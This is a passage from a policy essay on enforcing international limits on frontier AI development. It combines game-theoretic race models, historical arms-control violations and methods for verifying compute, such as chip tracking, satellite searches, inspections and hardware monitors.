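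Other researchers describe a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each is tempted to leave and catch a hare alone if he doubts the others. Similarly, each state prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the racers' own assumption that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would bring a decisive military advantage. They argue that, if so, a race towards it could provoke a great-power war or end with nobody in control of the AI, so states that put survival first should prefer to stop together.

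Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give payoffs for both games:

| What happens | Payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 3 each | 5 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

Only the order of the payoffs is meant to matter. The payoff from a joint race is lowered because of the danger of catastrophe, and the payoff from racing alone is lowered because a lead is considered unlikely to be decisive. The payoff from joint restraint is raised because cooperation would bring added benefits, such as shared safety research.

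Lowering the payoff from a joint race would not be enough by itself, because a state would still get 4 instead of 3 by racing against a restrained rival, and 1 instead of 0 by racing against a racing one. The game changes only when racing alone becomes worse than joint restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have made a stronger case that it is worse, since a state that races alone can also lose control of its AI. Their increase in the payoff from joint restraint, from 3 to 5, is less secure because it counts benefits of cooperation that a treaty would first have to achieve.

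Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show where one game turns into the other. Two countries each choose a normal or a hurried pace. The first to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either hurried, both also pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival hurries still has a chance x of finishing first. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

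(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose that finishing first is worth 100, finishing second is worth 20, and the slower country wins 30 per cent of the time. Hurrying then raises a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, which is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. If its leaders put the harm from the added danger at 10, they should hurry whatever the rival does. If they put it at 20, they should hold back as long as the rival does. A frightening accident or a new intelligence estimate could therefore move the same two countries from one game to the other.

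The game may also depend on what the parties promise to do. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests of how AI models act in such games, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. If that is right, a treaty on safety testing would need less punishment than a cap on training.

In the remaining candidate, one side's lead ends the game, which can happen with either set of payoffs. The other state may then never get a later round in which to punish a treaty violation.

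### Models of a race with a finish line

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, runs from 0, where a team does not mind losing, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster.

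If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between teams. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If e falls to 0.5, both choose full safety. Five teams with e at 1 choose 0.2 and face an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

If each of the two enemy teams knows the other's capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts back on safety. This result is awkward for the managerial school, which relies on transparency. But the teams in this model choose their level of safety only once and have no treaty to protect.

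In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two developers that can speed up, pause and react to each other over time. They find that restraint is harder to sustain if developers can hide new capabilities until release, because a developer can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Their model is closer to the position of states under a treaty, since a treaty also depends on how each side responds to the other. The developers in the model are companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China.

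*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology and decide when to use it and in how powerful a form. The game ends when one state wins a decisive advantage or causes a disaster. The paper finds that a state slightly behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up. If enmity is high, a capable state that is slightly behind takes risks because it could not win otherwise. It has more need to gamble than a state that has caught up, and more reason to than a state far behind.

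### How a decisive lead weakens punishment

The shallow treaty in the earlier example on punishment, with yearly payoffs of 5 for cheating alone, 3 for joint compliance and 1 for joint cheating, shows what a finish line does. With the discount factor again at 0.95, the value of complying forever is

3 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 60

If a state cheats for one year and the other then punishes it forever, the violator receives

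5 + 0.95 × 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 5 + 19 = 24

No sensible government would give up 60 for 24. Now suppose that cheating brings, with probability q, a decisive lead with a present value of 200, and that the violator then escapes the punishment. Cheating pays if

5 + 200q + 19(1 − q) > 60

which is true once q passes 36/181, or about 20 per cent. Harsher punishment would not help much. Even if the other state could reduce the violator's payoff to nothing in every later year, cheating would pay once q passed 27.5 per cent. A threat deters only in the cases where somebody can still carry it out.

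A race might also end in a catastrophe for both states. Let k be the chance that this happens if a state cheats, and count the catastrophe as a loss of 200, which makes it as bad as a decisive lead worth 200 is good. The table gives the chance of a decisive lead above which cheating pays:

| Value of the lead | No catastrophe | 10% chance of catastrophe | 30% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
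| 100 | 44% | 79% | Never pays |
| 200 | 20% | 36% | 80% |
| 400 | 9% | 17% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 7% | 15% |

Fear of catastrophe can partly serve the deterrent role that the enforcement school gives to penalties, and no government has to decide to impose it. But it only weakly deters leaders who believe that winning would be worth almost any sacrifice.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) are more hopeful because they assume a smaller prize for winning. They analyse treaties that states would monitor with tamper-resistant devices on AI chips. They value winning at 1.5 times continued cooperation and assume a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race. On these assumptions, a state should comply unless cheating gives it more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. If winning is instead worth 200 and complying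 60, the prize is 3.3 times the value of cooperation, and the same formula lowers the limit to 33 per cent.

Aarne and Petrie set the value of victory at 1.5 times that of cooperation, as a compromise. A government that wanted as much territory and wealth as possible might put it at 2 to 10 times, while one content with its present position would put it near 1. Nobody outside the two governments knows which description is more accurate.

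### What would change the calculation

The belief that control could be lost is the strongest influence in several of these models. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, and only restraint is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can last, depending on what each side expects. Root (2026) likewise finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding risks that build up over time could make cooperation possible.

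Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make it possible to say how much fear is needed. They base a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe from racing on surveys of AI researchers, and measure the cost of a catastrophe against the value of winning safely. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas give these results:

- If a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race.
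- If it costs between 1.6 and 8.9 times as much, each state pauses only if it expects the other to.
- If it costs more than that, each state pauses even if the other races.

In an uneven race, the two sides need to expect different levels of harm from a catastrophe before they will pause. Suppose that one state would win 73 per cent of the time if both moved at the same pace. If the laggard paused, this leader would too, as long as it expected the harm to be at least about 0.4 times the value of winning. The laggard would need to expect harm of 2.8 times that value, because it gains proportionally more from cutting corners. So a leader that wanted a pause might have to offer the laggard something in return. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves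 the chance of victory.

Progress on safety does not always reduce the total risk. In an example from Stafford and colleagues, both states use the most powerful version they can build whenever its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, both can settle on waiting. Research that reduced the danger from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore increase the total risk, because states would start using a technology they had been afraid to use.

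Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive sooner weaken the threat of punishment, because they leave less time in which punishment would hurt. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A government that believes this may doubt that any treaty will last long. Suppose it expects a 10 per cent chance each year that the treaty will collapse into a race, after which both states receive 1 a year. Complying is then worth about 34 instead of 60, and with a prize of 200 and no catastrophe, cheating is the better choice once the chance of a decisive lead passes 5 per cent. If the yearly chance of collapse is 30 per cent, that threshold falls to about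 1 per cent.

Abraham and colleagues reach a similar result with a repeated game, in which the threat of retaliation supports cooperation best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon could also make governments more afraid of catastrophe, since researchers would have less time to learn how to control the systems. The AI Futures Project makes an exception in its forecast for a deliberate slowdown, and a treaty that worked would cause one, so the forecast would no longer hold.

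Fear that the other side is cheating can prevent cooperation even in a stag hunt. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is below two-thirds. That threshold depends on a payoff of 0 for the state left behind. If a state's leaders would see being overtaken as a disaster, with a payoff of −10, they should race once the chance passes 15 per cent. The danger of catastrophe is also a weaker reason for restraint if the rival is already running the same risk.

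If a government races only because it fears that its rival is racing, managerial remedies such as inspections and early explanations would be valuable, because they can persuade it that the rival is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same assurance would not remove the temptation to cheat, since a state gains most by cheating while its partner complies.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

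American policymakers have mostly described AI development as a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended pursuing AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

Concern about catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that Trump still intended to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main safeguard. EconoTimes reports in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*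 (2026) that Trump repeated this position in Shenzhen two months later, while Xi asked the two countries to address AI's security risks together.

Xi's reported words concern safety and human control, and do not commit China to build AI more slowly. They are also weak evidence of his intentions, since a country that is behind has an interest in rules that restrain the country ahead. The evidence about China's conduct is mixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found in 2025 that neither China's public rhetoric nor its known investments showed that it was racing to build AGI. Roussel and colleagues report that in the same year the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

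The clearest calls to slow down have come from American companies. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety research can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead rival developers, soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of the leading companies.

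Observers cannot tell from public statements which game the states are in. A government that wants to win whatever the consequences will say that it must not fall behind, but so will one that would gladly stop if it trusted its rival.

### If no lead is decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of an AI race could dominate its rivals. The leader's AI might have to be far ahead of the others before it made a military difference, and armies would still need large numbers of drones and other weapons, which take time to build. Rivals could steal the leading model, since AI companies cannot yet keep out a determined state, or train their own systems on its answers. A state that feared domination might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

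If a lead is only temporary, ordinary punishment regains most of its deterrent effect. A prize of 200 is equivalent to about 10.5 a year forever, starting the year after the breach. Suppose instead that the violator receives 10.5 a year until its rival catches up, and then 1 a year. Even if cheating were certain to bring such a lead, the violator would gain from it only if the lead lasted at least five years. A four-year lead would give it about 58 in total, less than the 60 from complying.

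Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of their points is conclusive. AI that improves AI research could quickly widen a small lead, although they think this speed would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI. Better security could stop theft. Sabotage would be a dangerous substitute for treaty penalties, because an attack on a data centre could start a war. A violator might use a short lead to cripple its rival's ability to respond, which would make the lead permanent.

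Leaders base their decision on their own estimate of the chance of a decisive lead, even if experts think it too high. With no catastrophe, they would keep the treaty only if they put that chance below 20 per cent for a prize of 200, or below 4 per cent for a prize of 1,000. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour cooperation but still conclude that enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to respond to quite small breaches.

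## When states cheat in secret: the arms control record

Chayes and Chayes think governments rarely break treaties on purpose. Arms control is a hard test of that claim, because a government that secretly keeps a weapon may gain a lasting advantage over rivals that gave theirs up. A limit on frontier AI would create a similar temptation to cheat.

### Warships heavier than announced

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons and no cruiser 10,000. Japan also accepted a battle fleet three-fifths the size of the American or British fleet. The treaty required real sacrifices. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), a specialist blog, the United States gave up 771,000 tons of its biggest warships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000. Competition then moved to heavy cruisers and submarines,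 whose numbers the treaty did not limit.

Downs and colleagues use this treaty to show that states cheat deliberately. Their most striking example is the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, which was 95 per cent heavier than Japan had announced and carried 18-inch guns instead of 16-inch ones. But the treaty expired at the end of 1936, after Japan had given notice, and Japan did not order the *Yamato* until March 1937, so the ship shows successful deception but not a breach of the treaty.

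The cruisers are better evidence. Japan's *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* were each about 20 per cent heavier than announced. After another treaty in 1930 limited the total cruiser tonnage of the American, British and Japanese navies, Japan reported its Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons when they weighed about 11,000. A faction of Japanese officers under Admiral Kato Kanji had never accepted the smaller fleet and wanted to match the American one.

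The United States also stretched the rules. Its carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed nearly 36,000 tons each, above the 33,000-ton limit. The US Navy relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack, though it was debatable whether the clause covered these ships. That ambiguity may explain the American excess, but it cannot explain why a state would report a false weight for a cruiser.

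The historian Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues cite, concluded that the United States missed most of Japan's violations and that domestic politics prevented an effective response to those it detected. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, disputes the common claim that American officials had no solid information about the *Yamato* class until the occupation of Japan, though. Pyke (2016), in *Blinded by the Rising Sun?*, finds that American officials judged Japan's industrial weakness accurately but its technology and tactics poorly.

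### Germ weapons under a ban

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, making or keeping germ weapons. The Soviet Union helped to draft it but expanded its germ weapons programme after the convention came into force in 1975. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make vaccines and other medicines. Former Soviet officials have said that their government never believed the United States had ended its programme. The convention also had no inspections, so the risk of exposure looked small.

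In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible for years. Firm evidence of a Soviet biological weapons programme came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The American and British governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about the programme privately, since they were negotiating with him about much else. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted its existence in 1992. Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its laboratories, but the visits ended within a few years and never reached the main military sites.

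### Two readings of Krasnoyarsk

The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk broke the ABM Treaty's rule on early-warning radars because it stood far inside the border and faced northeast across Siberia. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) tell its history in detail in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, written for an American think tank sceptical of arms control. Former Soviet officials told researchers that their government first chose a legal site at Norilsk, in the far north, but building on permafrost there would have been slow and expensive. They knew that Krasnoyarsk would violate the treaty and expected the United States to treat this as a technicality. Some Pentagon officials suspected that the radar was meant to help direct a nationwide missile defence.

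The Soviet leadership reportedly approved the radar in 1979, and construction began in 1981 or 1982. American intelligence did not find it until July 1983, although one of its buildings would eventually stand 270 feet tall. Soviet diplomats said that the radar would track objects in space, a task for which it was badly designed. Gorbachev later offered to stop construction if the United States stopped work on radars in Greenland and Britain. He then offered to turn the site into an international space centre, but the United States insisted on demolition. In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to demolish the radar without conditions, and a month later his foreign minister called it a "clear violation".

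Chayes and Chayes accept that most observers considered the breach deliberate, but they stress that the ABM Treaty survived it. On this reading, years of patient diplomacy repaired a serious breach without destroying a useful agreement.

The enforcement school can point out that the United States withheld agreement on START because of the radar. In March 1987 President Reagan called compliance with past agreements an "essential prerequisite" for new ones. His government weakened that threat nine months later by signing the INF Treaty, but in 1988 it again refused to conclude START while the radar stood. By 1990 President Bush had quietly relaxed this condition and would sign START if the Soviet Union made reasonable progress in dismantling the radar, as it had by then promised to do.

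Koch and colleagues think constant pressure at the highest level probably did most to end the violation, together with Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West and more control over his own military. That seems right, and it partly supports each school. The pressure was diplomatic, but it worked because the Soviet government wanted something from the United States. Refusing to sign new agreements would not have moved a government that didn't want any.

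The United States also had time to wait. Radars of this size take five to seven years to build, and a state cannot hide them from satellites, which is why the treaty's drafters had restricted them. Breakout time, the time a violator needs to turn a breach into an advantage that others can no longer undo, was therefore much longer than the detection lag.

### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited its nuclear sites. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein's government began a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Western experts thought its main method, which used huge electromagnets, was obsolete. Some of the research took place at Tuwaitha, the centre the inspectors visited most, but they checked only the material and buildings Iraq had declared.

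Other governments learned the scale of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council ordered it to admit inspectors everywhere. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying away magnets for enriching uranium.

The inspectors destroyed the nuclear equipment, but Iraq went on filing false declarations about its nuclear programme and other weapons, and a defector revealed more of the nuclear programme in 1995. After American-led forces invaded in 2003, they found that Iraq had got rid of virtually all its banned weapons, most of them soon after 1991. Foreign governments had failed to detect the nuclear programme for almost a decade, and later fought a war over weapons that no longer existed.

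North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 under Soviet pressure, but did not accept inspections until 1992. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, which can be used in bombs, on one occasion. The inspectors' chemical analysis soon showed that it had done so several times. In their 1993 article, Chayes and Chayes cite North Korea as a country that had given way to pressure and admitted inspectors. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty.

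The crisis ended in 1994 with the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and help with nuclear power. The freeze lasted eight years, but in the late 1990s North Korea began secretly buying equipment to enrich uranium. American officials confronted it in 2002, the deal collapsed, and North Korea left the treaty in January 2003. It tested its first bomb in 2006 and had tested six by late 2017. Koch and colleagues think its leader, Kim Jong-il, believed his regime's survival was at stake, which no aid package could easily have outweighed.

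### Syria and the 9M729 missile

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships took away for destruction. Within months, inspectors began to find gaps in the declaration. The convention allows states to own chlorine for industry, but Syrian forces used it as a weapon.

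In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators linked it chemically to Syria's stockpile. President Assad's government was fighting a civil war and evidently still found the weapons useful. Russia vetoed action in the Security Council. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base, and it struck again with Britain and France after another chemical attack in 2018. The other parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After Assad fell in December 2024, a new government promised to help inspectors find whatever remained.

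The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Russia developed one, the 9M729. American officials said that Russia began flight-testing it in 2008, and they suspected a violation by about 2011. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001. Russian leaders had complained that the treaty denied them missiles that China and other neighbours were free to build.

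The United States announced the violation in July 2014. Russia at first denied that the missile existed, and later said that its range was too short to break the treaty. In 2015 the Obama administration described the economic and military responses it was considering, but announced none. The Trump administration withdrew from the treaty in August 2019, which left Russia free to keep the missile.

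### How long the breaches stayed hidden

The table gives the detection lag for each breach. Where suspicion came long before firm evidence, it gives both dates.

| Breach | Started | Discovered | Detection lag | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overweight Japanese cruisers | Around 1930 | Mostly after the treaty expired | Six years or more | No effective response |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975 | Suspected 1979, confirmed 1989 | 4 to 14 years | Russia admitted the programme in 1992, but never opened the main military sites |
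| Krasnoyarsk radar | 1981 or 1982 | 1983 | 1 to 2 years | The Soviet Union admitted the breach in 1989 and dismantled the radar |
| Iraqi nuclear programme | Early 1980s | 1991 | About 9 years | Inspectors dismantled it after a war |
| North Korean plutonium declaration | 1992 | 1992 | Months | A deal froze production for eight years |
| North Korean uranium enrichment | Late 1990s | 2002 | About 4 years | North Korea left the treaty and built bombs |
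| Syrian chemical weapons | 2013 | Suspected 2014, confirmed 2017 | Months to 3½ years | Limited air strikes, and Syria kept some weapons |
| Russian 9M729 missile | 2008 | Suspected 2011, announced 2014 | 3 to 6 years | Russia kept the missile and the treaty ended |

Satellites found the radar quickly because it was enormous and stood in the open. Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration quickly because they could take samples at the plant. Breaches inside ordinary-looking buildings lasted much longer, and it often took a defector, an accident or a lost war to expose them.

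Quick discovery did not guarantee a good outcome. North Korea's plutonium declaration had the shortest lag in the table, yet North Korea is the only one of these states that built a nuclear bomb despite promising not to.

### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, that the risk of detection deters a state only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He examined what those consequences might be in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?" He warned that a violator would plan how to escape the penalty as carefully as it planned how to escape discovery.

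According to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001), Iklé expected little from world opinion because the public forgets quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions might restrain a cautious government but not an adventurous one. He also thought sanctions would be hard to keep up, since the injured state might value its long-term policies more than punishing a past violation.

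Iklé distinguished military responses that restore the balance from those that punish the violator. To restore the balance, the injured state builds whatever it would have built without the treaty. Iklé described how this looks to a cheat as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The violator gets ahead if nobody notices the breach, and otherwise ends up where it would have been without the treaty.

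In the repeated game described earlier, a return to joint cheating punishes a violator because both states prefer joint compliance. But Iklé had in mind a violator that never valued the treaty and joined it only to get ahead. Such a state loses nothing when the treaty collapses, so to deter it, the others must threaten to leave it worse off than if there had been no treaty, for example by arming faster than they had ever planned to.

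That threat requires what Iklé called a "double sacrifice". The injured country's citizens must pay for more weapons and accept a more dangerous arms race. A democratic government has to persuade them to accept both, often with evidence from secret sources that it does not want to reveal.

Democracies have often hesitated to act against violations. When Germany evaded the Treaty of Versailles's limits on its army after the First World War, Britain and France disagreed about how strictly to respond. Koch and colleagues find that threats of military occupation worked best, but the two governments seldom made them. When Hitler openly rejected the limits in 1935, they only protested. In the 1980s the American senator Malcolm Wallop argued that Western democracies come to value the process of arms control above its results.

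But states do not always hesitate. The United States pressed its demand over Krasnoyarsk for six years with little support from its allies. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, said sanctions played an important part in bringing North Korea to a deal. Koch and colleagues suggest that much depends on which side cares more. In three of their four cases, the violator generally had a much greater stake in cheating than the other parties had in stopping it.

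Treaties with many members have a further weakness, because a breach may threaten only a few of them. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. Allies may also doubt the evidence. In the early 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union and its partners of using toxins known as "yellow rain" in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to prove the charge, and many allies became less willing to trust its later accusations.

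### Famous violations are a selected sample

People remember these cases because the states cheated and others found out. Koch and colleagues admit that critics could call their own four cases a skewed sample, since all of them involve violations. They add that arms agreements nobody ever violated are rare. That may be true if every minor breach counts, but states have largely kept several important promises:

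- The United States and Britain agreed in 1817 to limit their warships on the Great Lakes, and *Crisis in Arms Control (1984)* singles out this agreement for its durability.
- The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963.
- The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under the INF Treaty by 1991, long before Russia tested the 9M729.
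- By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles that they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

The last two promises were deep, so the record does not support the view that states keep only easy ones. However, the British government says Russian agents used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, which suggests that Russia had not declared all its chemical weapons.

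About 190 states have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA's board has found six of them in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. That is about 3 per cent, which fits Chayes and Chayes's claim. But most members never wanted a bomb. If 20 states were ever seriously tempted, including these six, the rate among those 20 would be 30 per cent. Nobody knows how many were tempted, and any undiscovered cheating would raise the rate further.

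Downs and colleagues argue that studying violations can still help explain why states cheat, even though it cannot show how often they do. The motives in these cases were mostly military advantage, fear of a rival or regime survival. Lack of money or skill explains none of the violations, although cost influenced where the Soviet Union put its radar. Deliberate breach may well be rare among all the states that sign arms treaties, but a limit on frontier AI would have to restrain the states with the most to gain from breaking it.

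## Could a hidden AI programme be found in time?

Both schools want each party to an AI agreement to know what the others are doing. The managerial school wants this mainly to reassure each government that its rival is keeping the treaty too, while the enforcement school wants it so that breaches can be punished. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, points out that both approaches depend on information about breaches.

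Reassurance and punishment need different evidence. A government that wants to reassure others can open its declared sites, and it usually matters little if inspections take a few months. Evidence for punishment must also cover undeclared sites and arrive while the other side can still respond. It has to convince people who would rather not act, which the United States failed to do with its "yellow rain" charges.

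### Who would notice a breach

Dai argues that how a treaty is monitored depends on whether the victims of a breach can easily tell who is harming them, and whether their own government wants to protect them. An exporter shut out of a foreign market notices at once and complains to its government, so trade treaties need few inspectors. Victims of torture also know who harmed them, but it was their own state, so human rights treaties rely on victims and campaigning groups. Victims of pollution often cannot trace its source, and their governments may be sheltering polluters at home. Campaigners then do much of the detecting, as EIA did with the Chinese foam makers.

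When a state breaches an arms control treaty, the victims are other states. They badly want to know about the breach, but a secret weapon has no visible effect on them until somebody tests or uses it. They must therefore pay for monitoring, either by watching each other or by funding an organisation such as the IAEA. A secret AI training run would be equally hard to notice from abroad, so governments would have to monitor for one too.

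The number of parties to a treaty affects who inspects. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a paper from a two-day research event in April 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used Uppsala University's data on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Treaties between two parties used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, while treaties with more members used an organisation's inspectors 47 per cent of the time. An organisation's inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors did.

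If this pattern holds, an agreement between the United States and China would look more like the INF Treaty than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. But the data only cover what negotiators chose, so they can't be used to judge which arrangement was best at detecting cheating.

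### Following the chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms supply their fast memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could count new chips at the factories and track them to registered data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work for now, because no state could secretly build a factory for frontier chips.

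Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Using public information, the research group Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more work could reduce the number of unmatched chips to around a million, still enough for ten clusters of 100,000. Knowing who owns a chip is also not enough to locate it, and Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the chips.

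Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider tracking chips more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites. Chip-tracking records would reveal how much computing power each country has and who controls it, information that governments may want to hide. The Chinese government would also have to trust chip counts made largely outside China, or send its own inspectors to the chip factories.

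### Looking for the buildings

Satellites can find a large data centre without its government's permission, and they reveal little that rivals could not already photograph. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that cooling equipment usually reveals a site. Analysts can estimate the site's capacity quite closely by comparing images with building permits and hardware specifications.

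Searching satellite images for data centres works well down to about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In one test, a program found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. If a state deliberately hides its data centre, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

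Electricity records have similar limits. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out, and an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than that. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, but many ordinary businesses do too, so the smaller data centres are harder to identify. Foreign analysts would also need the power company's cooperation, which a state running a secret programme would be very unlikely to allow.

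### Inspectors in the data centre

Governments could begin physical inspections almost immediately, as Scher and Thiergart point out. Inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. This would provide an independent check, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that companies' own reports cannot replace one.

Inspectors can count chips without learning what the chips are computing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast this with chemical weapons inspections, where finding sarin is enough to establish a violation because sarin has no civilian use. The same AI cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors would need rare skills to tell the difference, but international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

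Inspectors could check the computing itself by asking a developer to log its work, then rerunning a random sample and comparing the results. The reruns could expose the developer's models, data and code. Scher and Thiergart therefore want them to take place in a data centre that both countries trust not to leak, but nobody has built one.

A cruder method, which reveals much less, is for inspectors to divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, but they could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology and without seeing any code.

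### Monitors on and near the chips

Devices could watch continuously where inspectors can only visit. Baker and colleagues describe three versions, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself:

- Security features built into the chip would record what it does. They could give the most precise evidence, but only if both countries trusted the manufacturer, and some existing chips might need replacing.
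- Network taps would copy the data passing between chips and check that they match the declared work. Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, though the copied data might include valuable secrets.
- Sensors would measure physical signs such as power use, to show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. They collect less sensitive data, but someone must still rerun parts of the work to check the declaration.

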